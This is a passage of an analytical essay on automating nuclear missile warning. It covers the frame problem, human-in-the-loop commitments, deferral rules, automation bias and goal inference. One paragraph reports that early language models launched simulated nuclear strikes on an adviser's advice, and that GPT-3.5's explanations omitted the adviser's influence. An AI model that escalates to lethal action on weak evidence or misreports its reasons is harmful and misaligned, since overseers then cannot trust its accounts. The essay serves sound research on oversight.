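The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the problem with a program that has two rules, that painting an object changes its color and that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue, then moves it from the house to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the program can deduce only that it is in the garden, because its rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object also changes its color.

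The designer can add a rule that moving an object does not change its color, and another that painting it does not change its position. But a program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such rules, so one with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

A better solution is to assume that everything stays as it was unless there is evidence of a change. Ordinary logic can't express this assumption, because it never lets a new fact cancel an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed "nonmonotonic" logics, in which a new fact can do so. They had to deal with many complications, such as simultaneous actions and indirect effects, but the encyclopedia describes the narrow problem as "more-or-less solved". McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, already thought so, and wanted a different name for the wider problem that philosophers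 were discussing.

A warning system could use this solution. Once somebody entered Khrushchev's arrival in New York, the program would treat him as being there until it received other information. That is a sensible default, but if he flew home and nobody reported it, the program would keep discounting alarms.

The wider problem is how a program could tell that his whereabouts had anything to do with a radar signal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) summarizes the rest of the story. The designers try a robot that works out all the consequences of its actions, and it is still deducing them when the bomb explodes.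 They then build one designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still identifying those when the bomb explodes.

A program that had ten minutes to check every known fact about world politics against a missile alarm could get stuck in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there is no shortcut, because anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else. He compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Fast searching doesn't solve it. The encyclopedia notes that a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but that this doesn't explain how a program would work out that it needed to look up bananas and mandolins.

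Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, objected that a program given a list of relevant facts for each type of situation, such as a crisis or a state visit, would still have to recognize the type of situation first. To do that, it would have to pick out the relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a still wider context. For example, the program would need information about what else was happening and how Khrushchev usually behaved to tell whether his stormy speech at the United Nations was part of a crisis or ordinary Cold War posturing.

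Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) describes the various objections that philosophers raise under this name as "merely superficially related" to the original problem. That may be right about the name, but the designer of a warning system would still face the relevance problem. A stronger reply is that the problem never arises for many useful programs, because they work in narrow areas such as chess, where the designer knows in advance which facts can matter. This is roughly true of tracking a missile, but not of judging whether a government would launch one.

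### A rule and its exceptions

Even after a designer identifies a relevant fact, no finite list of exceptions will make a rule about it safe. McCarthy named this the qualification problem.

McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, imagines posing a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. The listener suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the listener proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. McCarthy gives up and tells him the answer, but the listener objects that the boat might have a leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

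A rule about an adversary invites the same treatment. The reason that people attribute to Slemon at Thule could become:

*If their leader is on our soil, discount the alarm.*

The worked example divided the odds of an attack by 20 because the adversary's leader was in New York. That discount may no longer hold after a coup, since the people who now control the missiles may not care what happens to him. The designer can add an exception for coups, but the program then has to recognize one, perhaps from tanks in the capital and silence on the radio, and distinguish it from a parade. A leader's absence may also make a coup easier. Khrushchev was on holiday when his colleagues moved to depose him in 1964, and so was Mikhail Gorbachev when plotters tried to remove him in 1991.

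A missile crew might also launch without orders. The leader's location would then be irrelevant, because he didn't decide to launch. To allow for this, the program needs information about who is physically able to launch and what an unauthorized launch would look like. A small number of missiles would be consistent with an unauthorized launch, but also with a fault in the warning system, which is how Petrov interpreted it.

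The missiles might come from a third country whose leader is safely at home. So "their leader" has to mean the leader of whoever launched the missiles, and the program must identify the attacker before it can apply the rule. A launch site on land is a good clue, but a submarine could belong to any of several countries.

The leader's colleagues might also consider him expendable, or he might be willing to die. No sensor or news report would reveal this. The program would need to estimate how the leadership makes decisions, who his rivals are, and how much they would sacrifice for surprise. The rule was supposed to make this kind of knowledge of the adversary unnecessary.

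Finally, the report of his whereabouts might be false. He may have flown home overnight or sent a double, or a clerk may have entered last week's itinerary. The program therefore also needs information about where the report came from, how old it is, and how often that source has been wrong.

After these repairs, the rule is something like this:

*If a recent and reliable report places the leader of whichever country launched the missiles on our soil, and he still controls those missiles, and nobody could have launched them without his order, and neither he nor his colleagues would accept his death, discount the alarm.*

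"Recent", "reliable" and "controls" each need their own rules. Even "on our soil" is open to dispute. *Context in Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the field, quotes McCarthy on an opponent who disputes the word "on" in "The book is on the table" by asking what could be between the book and the table. One could similarly ask whether a leader is on American soil while his plane is an hour from New York. The repaired rule still gives the wrong answer if the leader has just died in his hotel.

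Someone who thinks of context as a probability has a good reply, which is that the program doesn't need to name the exceptions. Let *e* be the probability that some exception applies, whether or not anybody has thought of it, and let *k* be how many times more likely than usual an attack is when one does. The trip then multiplies the odds of an attack by roughly:

(1 − *e*) ÷ 20 + *e* × *k*

If *e* is 5% and an exception only cancels the discount, so that *k* is 1, this comes to 0.0975. The trip then makes an attack about 10 times less likely, rather than 20 times. But if the typical exception is an event such as a coup that makes an attack ten times as likely as usual, so that *k* is 10, the result is about 0.55, and the trip reduces the likelihood of an attack by a little less than half.

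So a designer can allow for unknown exceptions only by guessing two more numbers, and the value of the whole rule depends on them. McCarthy had a different objection to probabilities. People solving the puzzle don't assign a low probability to the sea monster, because they never consider it. They first form a picture of the normal situation, and a program would need some way to do the same. Reserving some probability for "something else" partly answers this objection, but it doesn't help much in weighing new evidence, because nobody can say how likely a particular radar track would be if it had a cause nobody had thought of.

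McCarthy's proposal, "circumscription", has a program assume that nothing abnormal is going on unless the known facts imply it. For example, the program assumes that a boat works unless it learns of a leak. This is safe in a puzzle, which by convention includes everything that matters, but McCarthy wrote that in life it is only a conjecture. *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, from the same work, suggests that a cautious program could look for more facts before acting on such a conjecture. A program that used circumscription to decide whether to launch missiles would be relying on the conjecture that it had all the relevant facts.

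### McCarthy's attempt to formalize context

McCarthy later tried to make context itself something a program could reason about. *Notes on Formalizing Context* (McCarthy, 1993) uses the formula *ist(c, p)* to mean that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*. For example, Holmes is a detective in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories but a Supreme Court justice in the context of American legal history. "Lifting" rules determine how a program can carry a statement from one context into another and what it has to change in the statement.

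A designer could use this to keep the rule about the leader short. The rule would hold in a context where the leader controls the missiles, and a lifting rule would stop the program from applying it during a coup. But the program would still have to recognize which context it was in, and the exceptions would reappear in that step.

McCarthy called some contexts "rich", including that of an ordinary conversation, because nobody can list everything the participants take for granted. A program can still use some facts about a rich context without having all of them. The more ambitious goal was a program that could reason beyond its own assumptions, as people did when they imagined weightlessness long before anyone had been to space. At Thule, this would have meant questioning whether an object rising through the radar beams had to be a missile. McCarthy wrote that when and how a program should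 do this was "entirely an open subject".

### Systems that learn from examples

Thompson was writing about expert systems, whose rules people write by hand. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to describe every relevant circumstance for it. The claim that automated judgment depends on an exhaustive description is therefore false of modern systems, if taken literally.

Dreyfus's objection may not apply either. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler 2008) says that Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that intelligent behavior depends on internal representations of the world. A system that doesn't store its knowledge as a list of sentences might avoid some of the difficulty, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think neural networks face it too.

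How much learning would help depends on the examples. A classifier trained on a few months of real recordings from Thule would probably have encountered the moon's echoes, and could have learned to treat them as background without anyone specifying them in advance. If it had trained only on simulated missiles, meteors and aurora, it would have had the same gap as the original program. Its designers would probably have tested it on examples from the same simulator, so the tests wouldn't have exposed the gap. Thompson's point about simulation therefore still applies to systems that learn, at least for attacks, because people have to invent every example of an attack. The point is much weaker for false alarms, because a radar station records real peacetime signals every day.

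The most important development for strategic context is the language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and reasons in words. Historians, diplomats and journalists have written at length about coups, rogue officers and political doubles, without having to foresee that their work might help interpret a radar alarm. Much of the context that Thompson thought no designer could write down in advance therefore already exists in writing, though not as rules. Someone would still have to supply the latest events and any secret intelligence.

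Researchers have begun to test whether such a model picks out the right facts. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turns the frame problem into a written prompt for language models. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a method for reasoning about actions in which a language model tracks how each action changes a situation. DeepSeek-V3 did well on all of the paper's three benchmarks, but GPT-4o mini sometimes did worse with the method than with ordinary prompting. The paper relates the remaining errors to the frame problem, the qualification problem and the difficulty of working out indirect effects. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may make fewer of these errors. Still, the result suggests that replacing written rules with learning doesn't automatically solve the old problems.

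### Do people meet the standard?

If reliable judgment required a complete list of relevant circumstances, no officer could judge reliably either. Petrov had no list of everything that could trigger a satellite missile warning, and as far as anyone knows he wasn't thinking about sunlight on high clouds.

Smith accepted that people, like computers, reason from partial models. He wrote that giving a person a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should make us uneasy for much the same reasons as giving the decision to a machine. He suggested using arms treaties to slow the weapons down. His paper is therefore more an argument against fast decisions than an argument against computers.

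Thompson's remedy is human supervision, so the essay's argument depends on people differing from computers in some way. One possible difference, found in Smith's paper, is that we expect people to be reliable and responsible, not correct in every case. For example, we expect a soldier to interpret orders in light of the situation, and a court-martial can punish one who murders civilians even under strict orders. In a 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith developed this idea into a distinction between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is the calculation at which computers excel. Judgment is deliberation by someone committed to understanding the world correctly and who takes responsibility for acting well in it. Smith thinks current AI systems are doing only reckoning.

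This distinction is partly about responsibility, so it doesn't settle whether a person or a machine would make fewer mistakes. A machine could predict attacks better than any colonel and still lack judgment in Smith's sense. Someone might reasonably refuse to let it decide because it lacks that judgment, but that objection would be different from Thompson's.

Dreyfus also thought that people differ from machines because their background familiarity with the world lets them step back and see what is relevant. The encyclopedia notes that he doesn't explain how they do this. If people can do it, that is at least as much reason to think it can be done as to think machines can't do it.

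The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied to the philosophers that people often overlook the consequences of their actions, as novice chess players do. A program that sometimes stops checking consequences too early would make the same kind of mistake. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to decide where the program should stop. That is a fair criticism of a theory of the mind, but an engineer can choose a stopping point without such a theory and test how well it works, as chess programmers do. In missile warning, however, there are few real cases for testing either the program or the officers.

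### Noticing that something is odd

A system can notice that something is wrong without having a list of exceptions. The object over Thule climbed far too slowly for a missile, and a program could have flagged this by checking whether it was moving as a missile would. The moon fails that test, and so would many other things the program's designers had never considered. Similarly, a program can use McCarthy's category of "something wrong with the boat" without a list of every possible defect.

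A program could apply similar checks to context. If its designers expect a nuclear attack to follow a long crisis, the program can flag an alarm that comes without one, even if it can't explain the mismatch. This weakens Thompson's argument considerably, since a gap in the specification is less dangerous if the system can often detect situations its designers didn't foresee.

A false alarm can look like a real warning. The data that reached NORAD's displays in November 1979 came from a simulation designed to resemble a Soviet attack. The data themselves gave little reason for doubt, but other sensors detected no attack, which showed that the alarm was false.

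An oddity can also have either a harmless or a hostile explanation. An object that climbs too slowly and has no predicted impact point might be the moon, or it might be a new weapon on a path that the designers hadn't considered. NORAD's procedures allowed for the possibility that the sudden loss of a sensor during a crisis meant sabotage, but on a quiet day a broken cable would be the obvious explanation. To decide between them, the program needs information about the crisis, the cable and whoever might have cut it. It could pass the case to a person instead, but that person would need the same information and would have only a few minutes to find it.

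## The view that the judgment should stay with a person

If a program may not have all the relevant facts, a natural remedy is to leave the final decision to a person. Thompson recommended this in the 1980s, and most nuclear-armed governments have since promised some version of it. More recently, two scholars have defended the idea. They accept that computers are getting very good at prediction, and they expect this to make people more important in war.

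### Prediction and judgment

When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper bread, for example, increases the demand for butter. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply this principle to machine learning. They argue that by making prediction easier, it raises the value of good data and clear judgment, both of which may be scarce in war.

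Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), defines prediction as using the available data to fill in missing information about the present or the future, and judgment as deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. This definition of judgment matches an economic model in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. In the model, someone chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and judgment is the effort of working out what the risky action would be worth in each possible situation.

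By these definitions, "Would they attack now?" calls for prediction. An officer has to infer whether Moscow has launched missiles, and Khrushchev's visit to New York is data that helps. Petrov's estimate of 50-50 was also a prediction. Somebody uses judgment when deciding how much worse a mistaken launch would be than a mistaken delay, and that comparison sets the decision threshold. Petrov's wish not to start a third world war was a judgment.

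So a machine could answer Slemon's question even if people must supply the judgment. The better reason to have a person answer it is the shortage of data. Goldfarb and Lindsay think machines do better where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people do better where data are sparse and judgment is difficult, as in strategy and command. They consider automation risky when the goal is clear but the data are sparse, because the machine will act on bad predictions. Missile warning has plenty of data about ordinary sensor readings but none about nuclear attacks.

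But officers have no more nuclear attacks to learn from than machines do. They have to rely on general knowledge of how governments behave, which may or may not be enough. Goldfarb and Lindsay claim only that people have a comparative advantage in such cases, and people can have that advantage and still judge badly.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also give people some work that doesn't fit their strict definition of judgment. People would decide which data to collect and which predictions to make, and notice when changed circumstances have made the existing data irrelevant. Deciding to ask where Khrushchev was is an example. This is the relevance problem again, and it is a stronger reason to involve a person than the definition of judgment is.

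Even judgment in the strict sense can be made before an alarm. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that if people can specify in advance which action to take under which conditions, a machine can apply that judgment to many cases. A president could decide in peacetime that nobody should launch at a posterior below 99%. But the right threshold depends on details such as whether one missile or a thousand are on the way, and whether the other side is answering the phone. Settling all of this beforehand would require the kind of list that Thompson thought nobody could finish.

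### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official statements, which differ in scope.

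In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This covers the decision but not the warning that leads to it. The Trump administration made a broader commitment in its May 2026 report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. A missile warning informs the president's decision, so this wording seems to cover the warning system too. Britain and France made a similar commitment jointly with the United States in 2022. Congress, in its defense act for fiscal year 2025, mentions only human action in carrying out the president's decisions.

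Russia told the 2026 conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. But in 2024 it had opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of all relevant weapons systems. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions will remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle.

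The UN General Assembly's December resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes further than most of these statements. It demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan abstained and the other six voted against.

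These votes don't necessarily mean the governments reject human control. The Singaporean institute RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text didn't reflect AI's potential benefits for these systems. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first.

None of the promises specifies what the person in control must be able to see or do. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments haven't clearly defined which actions must remain under human oversight. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorize an attack on them. An officer who had two minutes to decide, saw only the words "attack, highest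 confidence" and gave the authorization would meet that definition. Jensen and colleagues raise a similar concern that language models could shape the assessments and options that reach leaders, even if the leaders make every decision themselves.

### When should the machine ask?

Computer scientists have worked out a more exact division of labor. In the simplest version, a classifier can abstain, passing a case to a person instead of answering. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow gave a rule for when it should abstain. The classifier estimates the expected loss from each possible answer and abstains if asking a person would have a lower expected loss.

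For missile warning, the rule needs only one addition to the threshold formula, C_ask, which is the cost of asking a person. The machine should ask when:

C_ask ÷ C_miss < *p* < 1 − C_ask ÷ C_false

Suppose acting wrongly is 99 times as bad as waiting wrongly, so that C_miss is 1 and C_false is 99. If asking a person has a penalty of 0.1 on the same scale, the machine should ask whenever the probability of an attack is between 10% and about 99.9%. It treats the signal as a false alarm below this range and as an attack above it.

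The main drawback of asking is the time it takes, so C_ask rises as the missiles get closer. If C_ask reaches 0.5, the machine asks only when it puts the probability of an attack between 50% and about 99.5%. At 0.99, it never asks. A machine that followed Chow's rule would therefore stop consulting people when time was shortest, which would break a promise to involve a person in every case.

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for asking a person, whoever answers. A later approach, "learning to defer", takes account of how good the person is at each kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) describes a version in which the classifier trains on past cases that include the person's decisions, and learns when that person is likely to do better. It might classify a case itself with only 70% confidence because the person gets such cases right half the time, but hand over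 another at 95% because the person almost never gets that kind wrong.

This approach also allows for a person who knows things the classifier doesn't, such as where the Soviet premier is. In principle that suits a warning system well. But the training requires many cases for which the designers know both the right answer and the officer's answer, and no officer has ever judged a real nuclear attack. Designers could use drills instead, but they would have to assume that officers behave the same way in a drill as they would in a real attack.

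Both methods fail when the machine is confidently wrong, because it then never refers the case to a person. Chow's rule minimizes the expected loss only if the machine's probabilities are correct. In the example, if the machine calculated a 99.95% probability of attack from a moonrise, it would treat the moonrise as an attack. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in 2019 that a common type of neural network can be almost certain even about inputs very far from anything in its training data.

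Governments can remove part of this danger by requiring a person to approve any launch, however high the system's confidence. That requirement doesn't help if the system classifies a real attack as solar glare with high confidence, because it then reports nothing and nobody gets a chance to disagree.

The designers also have to decide whether the machine or the officer should account for the political context. Suppose the machine has already taken a crisis into account and raised the probability of an attack from 1% to 50%, as in the worked example. An officer who doesn't know this sees 50% on the screen, reasons that an attack is 100 times as likely in a crisis, and multiplies the odds by 100 again. The officer is now 99% sure, having counted the same crisis twice. To prevent this, the designers would have to display how the machine's estimate accounts for the political situation, or leave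 the context entirely to the officer.

### Do people overrule the machine?

A person who receives the machine's assessment can still fail to question it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. Messmer warns that operators may lack the time or information to challenge an AI system, and cites the American Patriot air defense system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were in the loop.

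Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, tested this in a situation modeled on Petrov's. Tao gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

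One group had no adviser. The other two saw risk assessments that Tao had written but attributed to an AI system. For one of these groups, the adviser was reliable in all four practice crises, while for the other it made one obvious mistake, rating a low-risk situation as high-risk. In the fifth crisis, the indicators didn't look dangerous, but the adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

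| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No adviser | 8.8% |
| Adviser that had always been reliable | 31.4% |
| Adviser that had failed once | 9.1% |

A reliable adviser more than tripled the launch rate, but an adviser that had made one earlier mistake had no such effect. The adviser based its assessments only on the same 25 indicators that the participants had. Participants with the reliable adviser also raised their own estimates of the danger, so they weren't merely obeying a recommendation they disbelieved.

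The groups were small. The percentages are consistent with 3 launches among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44, so the main result depends on about eight extra launches. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups is about 5 to 40 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Tao lists other limits. Most participants (68%) reported no relevant expertise, and the experiment tested the effect in only one crisis. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have trusted the system as they would any good adviser, not because it was a machine. Real commanders might take more care because the stakes are so high, but they might also be more biased, since they would be under more stress and might have years of good experience with the system instead of four practice rounds.

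The participants also seem to have been much more willing to launch than Petrov was. Tao found that people tended to strike once they put the chance of a North Korean launch above about 61%. According to the threshold formula, they considered a mistaken nuclear strike only about 1.6 times as bad as a mistaken failure to strike. With a threshold of 99%, an adviser's estimate of 67% would not have justified a launch even if everyone had believed it.

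Tao ran the same test on two early language models, ten times for each model and condition. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Neither launched without an adviser. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the warning data and never mentioned the adviser. Both models are long out of date, so these runs are mainly of historical interest.

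A much larger experiment suggests that automation bias depends on what people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as highly competent. The effect of that description supports Tao's suspicion that a trusted human adviser might also sway people.

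Neither experiment tests whether people can do what Slemon is said to have done. Tao's participants had all the evidence in front of them, so they didn't have to think of a relevant fact that was missing from the screen. The results show only that some people will act on a machine's warning even when they have good evidence against it.

### The USS Vincennes

People can also bring the wrong context to a warning. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanley Center, an American policy organization, presents this as a failure of automation, saying the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system misidentified the airliner as a fighter jet.

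The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending toward the ship and gaining speed.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and intelligence reports had warned of possible trouble around the Fourth of July. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's F-14 fighters also used. One operator reported a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. Once somebody called the approaching plane an F-14, others seem to have interpreted what they saw to fit. The investigators thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played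 a major part.

It was reasonable for the crew to think an attack more likely than usual, which in Bayesian terms means raising the prior. But the expectation also seems to have made them misread the evidence, so that they took a climbing aircraft to be descending. Bayes' rule keeps the prior separate from the likelihood ratio, and a machine that applied it wouldn't misread the altitude because of a gunfight. This is an advantage of the view that context is a probability.

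The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged that the same aircraft wasn't a threat. He too relied on context, including how Iranian aircraft had behaved before.

The year before, an American crew had made the opposite mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but didn't expect it to attack, because Iraq wasn't an enemy of the United States. Unlike in the nuclear false alarms, the attack was real, and the context made it harder to recognize. The Stark was still fresh in the minds of American crews in 1988, which probably made them less patient with an unidentified aircraft.

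These two cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they don't show how often context misleads officers. Crews in the Gulf correctly ignored many airliners, and nobody investigated those decisions.

### Would training and more time help?

One reply is that better training would reduce both faults. Tao's experiment partly supports this, since people who had seen the adviser fail launched about as rarely as people without an adviser. Petrov also had reasons to distrust his system. But this also means people may check a machine less carefully as it gets better. An officer whose system hasn't raised a false alarm in twenty years is more like the participants whose adviser had never failed.

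Drills with deliberate failures could keep officers skeptical of a system that rarely fails in real use. Tao's participants saw the mistake only minutes before the test, so it is unclear how long the effect would last. The experiment also didn't include a final crisis in which the adviser correctly warned of an attack that looked harmless. Without one, nobody can tell whether the failure taught people to weigh the evidence or simply to ignore the adviser, which would lead them to miss real attacks.

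Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. That doesn't rule out reducing it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and argue that the services' different doctrine and training affected how much crews relied on automation.

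Training can also make the Vincennes problem worse. A crew that practices mainly on simulated attacks will come to expect attacks to be common, like a classifier whose training data are half attacks. Engineers can correct the classifier with a single multiplication but have no equally simple way to correct a crew. Drills would need to include many harmless aircraft and dull false alarms, which is hard to justify when training time is short.

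More time should help with both faults, provided new information arrives while people wait. The Vincennes fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. A few more minutes would have shown that the plane was keeping to its route, but if it had been an attacking fighter, it could have killed the ship's crew in that time.

Messmer thinks AI in missile warning systems could analyse data faster, giving leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. The UN General Assembly worries that AI in these systems could instead shorten the time for a response. Either could happen, because a commander who gets a warning three minutes sooner can either use the extra time to check it or launch three minutes earlier.

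As an inexpensive precaution, officers could record their own estimate of the chance of an attack before they see the machine's. The machine's number then couldn't influence theirs, and a large disagreement would be a reason to investigate. This should reduce automation bias, but it would not have saved the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, because the crew were expecting an attack before they looked at the screen.

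## How much sensor data can show about intent

The crew of the Vincennes believed that a climbing aircraft was descending. A computer could have corrected them, because radar measures altitude. But the crew most needed to know whether the pilot meant to attack, and a program would have to infer that from the aircraft's movements, because radar doesn't measure intent.

Inferring intent from sensor data matters most before a launch, while the adversary's bombers, submarines and mobile launchers are moving and can still turn back. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so once one appears to be in the air, ideas about intent mainly help people judge whether it is really there, as they did for Stanislav Petrov in 1983.

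### Working backward from actions to goals

Computer scientists call the task goal recognition or plan recognition. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, introduce it with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns around and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or finished an errand such as posting a letter, or she may just be erratic. Their method, inverse planning, predicts what she would do if she had each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to work backward:

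P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior probability of the goal, and the term before it is the probability of the actions for someone who has that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so the results add up to 1.

To find how probable the actions are, the program needs a model of how people pursue goals. The usual model assumes that they are roughly rational, so they prefer cheaper routes but don't always take the cheapest:

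P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here the cost is the cost of the best plan that starts with the action, and β sets how strongly the actor prefers low-cost plans. If β is 0, the actor chooses at random, and if it is very high, the actor almost always takes the lowest-cost plan. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compute these costs with ordinary planning software, so nobody has to write out every possible plan in advance. This partly answers Thompson, though someone still has to list the possible goals.

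Movement is evidence about someone's goal only where different goals would lead to different movements. In one of Baker and colleagues' experiments, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze toward one of three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The model predicted their ratings closely. In some mazes, the shortest routes to goals A and B were the same until the dot passed a wall, and people rated A and B about equally likely until then. In others, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. If the dot went around the wall anyway, people thought B less likely, since anyone heading for B would have used the gap.

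### An approaching aircraft

Suppose an unidentified aircraft is flying toward the coast. The pilot may be planning an attack, making a probe (a flight to test the country's defenses), or passing through. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Intent | Prior | Probability of this approach | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Probe | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.171 | 0.41 |
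| Transit | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.240 | 0.57 |

The aircraft's approach makes a harmless transit less likely, since most aircraft in transit would be on some other heading. The probability of an attack therefore rises from 1% to about 2%. But a probe is still 19 times as likely as an attack, as it was before the radar picked up the aircraft, because both would produce the same track and the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

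Watching for longer doesn't help much. If the aircraft keeps coming for two more stretches, each with the same probabilities as the first, the probability of a transit falls to 13%, that of a probe rises to 83%, and that of an attack reaches only 4%. The probability of an attack can never exceed 5% as long as attackers and probing pilots fly the same way. A more detailed track may not help either. Masters and Sardiña (2018), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*, showed that a program guessing a destination can rank the possibilities just as well from the starting point and current position as from the whole track.

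The program needs outside knowledge to distinguish an attack from a probe. If intelligence reports made an attack ten times as likely relative to the other two intents, the odds of an attack rather than a probe would be 10 to 19, and the ceiling on the probability of an attack would rise from 5% to 34%.

The tracks eventually differ, because a probing pilot normally turns back before the border. If 90% of attackers but only 5% of probing pilots would cross it, a crossing makes an attack about as likely as a probe. By then the aircraft may be minutes from its target. Innocent pilots also cross borders. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet air defense officers seem to have mistaken it for an American reconnaissance plane, and one had been flying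 in the area that night.

Years of radar logs could provide good estimates for most of the table, such as how often foreign aircraft probe the defenses and how often an airliner happens to head for the coast. But the logs couldn't provide the 1% figure for an attack if there had never been one.

The table also limits the possible intents to attack, probe and transit. In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected by flying a MiG-25 fighter low over the sea to Japan and landing at a civilian airport. A program limited to those three intents would probably have chosen attack or probe. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that proposes new goals as it observes more actions. In the paper's example, someone spelling a word with lettered blocks puts "i" on top of "n", and the program proposes "pink". Proposing words is much easier than proposing motives, because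 a dictionary already contains nearly all the words.

### How rational is the adversary?

How strongly a track suggests innocence also depends on β, the attacker's competence, which the observer usually has to assume. Suppose attackers can approach low, where radar has trouble seeing them, or high, which adds two units of risk. Airliners always fly high. Seeing a high approach then divides the odds that the aircraft is an attacker rather than an airliner by 1 + exp(2β). That is about 2 if β is 0.1, about 8 if β is 1, and about 56 if β is 2.

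Petrov's doubt about the five missiles also depended on how rational he expected an attacker to be. Assuming that one attack in ten would be small, rather than one in a hundred, amounts to assuming a less rational attacker (a lower β).

The standard model treats irrational behavior as random. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the model to infer goals from written descriptions of behavior, acknowledges that the model covers only unsystematic mistakes. A government that always underestimates its enemy's willingness to fight is making a systematic mistake, which a program that expects random errors would tend to attribute to a different goal.

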